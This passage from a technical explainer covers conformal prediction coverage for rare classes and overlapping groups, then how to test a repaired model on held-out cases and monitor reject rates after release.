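Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured the trade-off on photographs of 330 plant species. With a 90% target, the standard method had 90.1% coverage overall. Coverage was only 65.6% in an average that gave the 33 rarest species ten times the weight of the others. Using a separate threshold for each species raised that figure to 94.5%, but the prediction sets then contained 58 species on average, and 263 with a 95% target.

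Their compromise guarantees average coverage across species, so a rare species can still have poor coverage if others make up for it. It uses a single threshold but gives every species the same total weight in the calibration data, however many photographs it has. The correction for small samples is the largest value of a species' weight divided by its number of calibration photographs. With 330 equally weighted species, the correction is only 0.3 percentage points even if some species have one photograph each. At a 95% target, with scores that also accounted for how common each species was, the sets contained 4.4 species on average.

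Groups may also overlap, since a patient can be over 60, diabetic and a recent immigrant. Ten such yes-or-no properties give 1,024 combinations, most with too few cases to set their own threshold. Aldirawi and Guo instead calibrate each of the ten groups as a whole. One of their methods builds a set for each group and combines them, and the other applies the most cautious of the groups' thresholds to everyone. Both keep the promised average risk in every group, and neither always produces smaller sets. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) achieved more accurate coverage than the standard method in simulations with four overlapping groups. All these methods require someone to define the groups first.

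### Checking that the repair worked

Developers should test the old and repaired models on the same unfiltered sample, using cases that were not used to diagnose the error. Subedar and colleagues divided their patients into training and test groups before applying any filter, so they could score every version of their model on the same patients. If a repair corrects 30 wrong answers in a sample of 1,000 but makes 12 correct answers wrong, the error rate falls by 1.8 percentage points. Someone should still review the 12 new errors.

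The repair needs a separate test on new cases from the affected slice. In the hospital example, the developer asks the model about 50 slow-release tablets that were not used in any earlier step. If the error rate falls from 60% to 10% but the model still gives the five remaining wrong answers with 97% confidence, the repair has made confident errors rarer but no easier to catch.

A repair can also cause errors on related questions. If the model's advice to nurses is now that every tablet must be swallowed whole, it will be right for every slow-release tablet but wrong for patients who cannot swallow and whose tablets are safe to crush. The developer should therefore also test ordinary tablets, along with any subject whose documents the new filter treats differently from the old one. Subedar and colleagues found that the same filter could improve predictions of one outcome and worsen predictions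 of another, so if a model has several tasks, the developer should check each one.

After release, developers can monitor the shares of cases that the system rejects, flags or abstains on, separately for each group and source. This requires no labels. If a filter normally rejects 5% of the 400 records a group supplies each week, the weekly figure will usually stay between about 3% and 7% when nothing has changed. If the developer watched 20 such groups, an alarm for figures outside that range would go off by chance about 50 times a year. Widening the range to three standard errors, about 2% to 8%, reduces this to about three false alarms a year.

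The answers can be wrong even when the shares are stable, so someone should also keep labelling a small random sample of incoming cases. When an alarm goes off, the saved rejects and their scores can show whether the filter has changed or the incoming records have.
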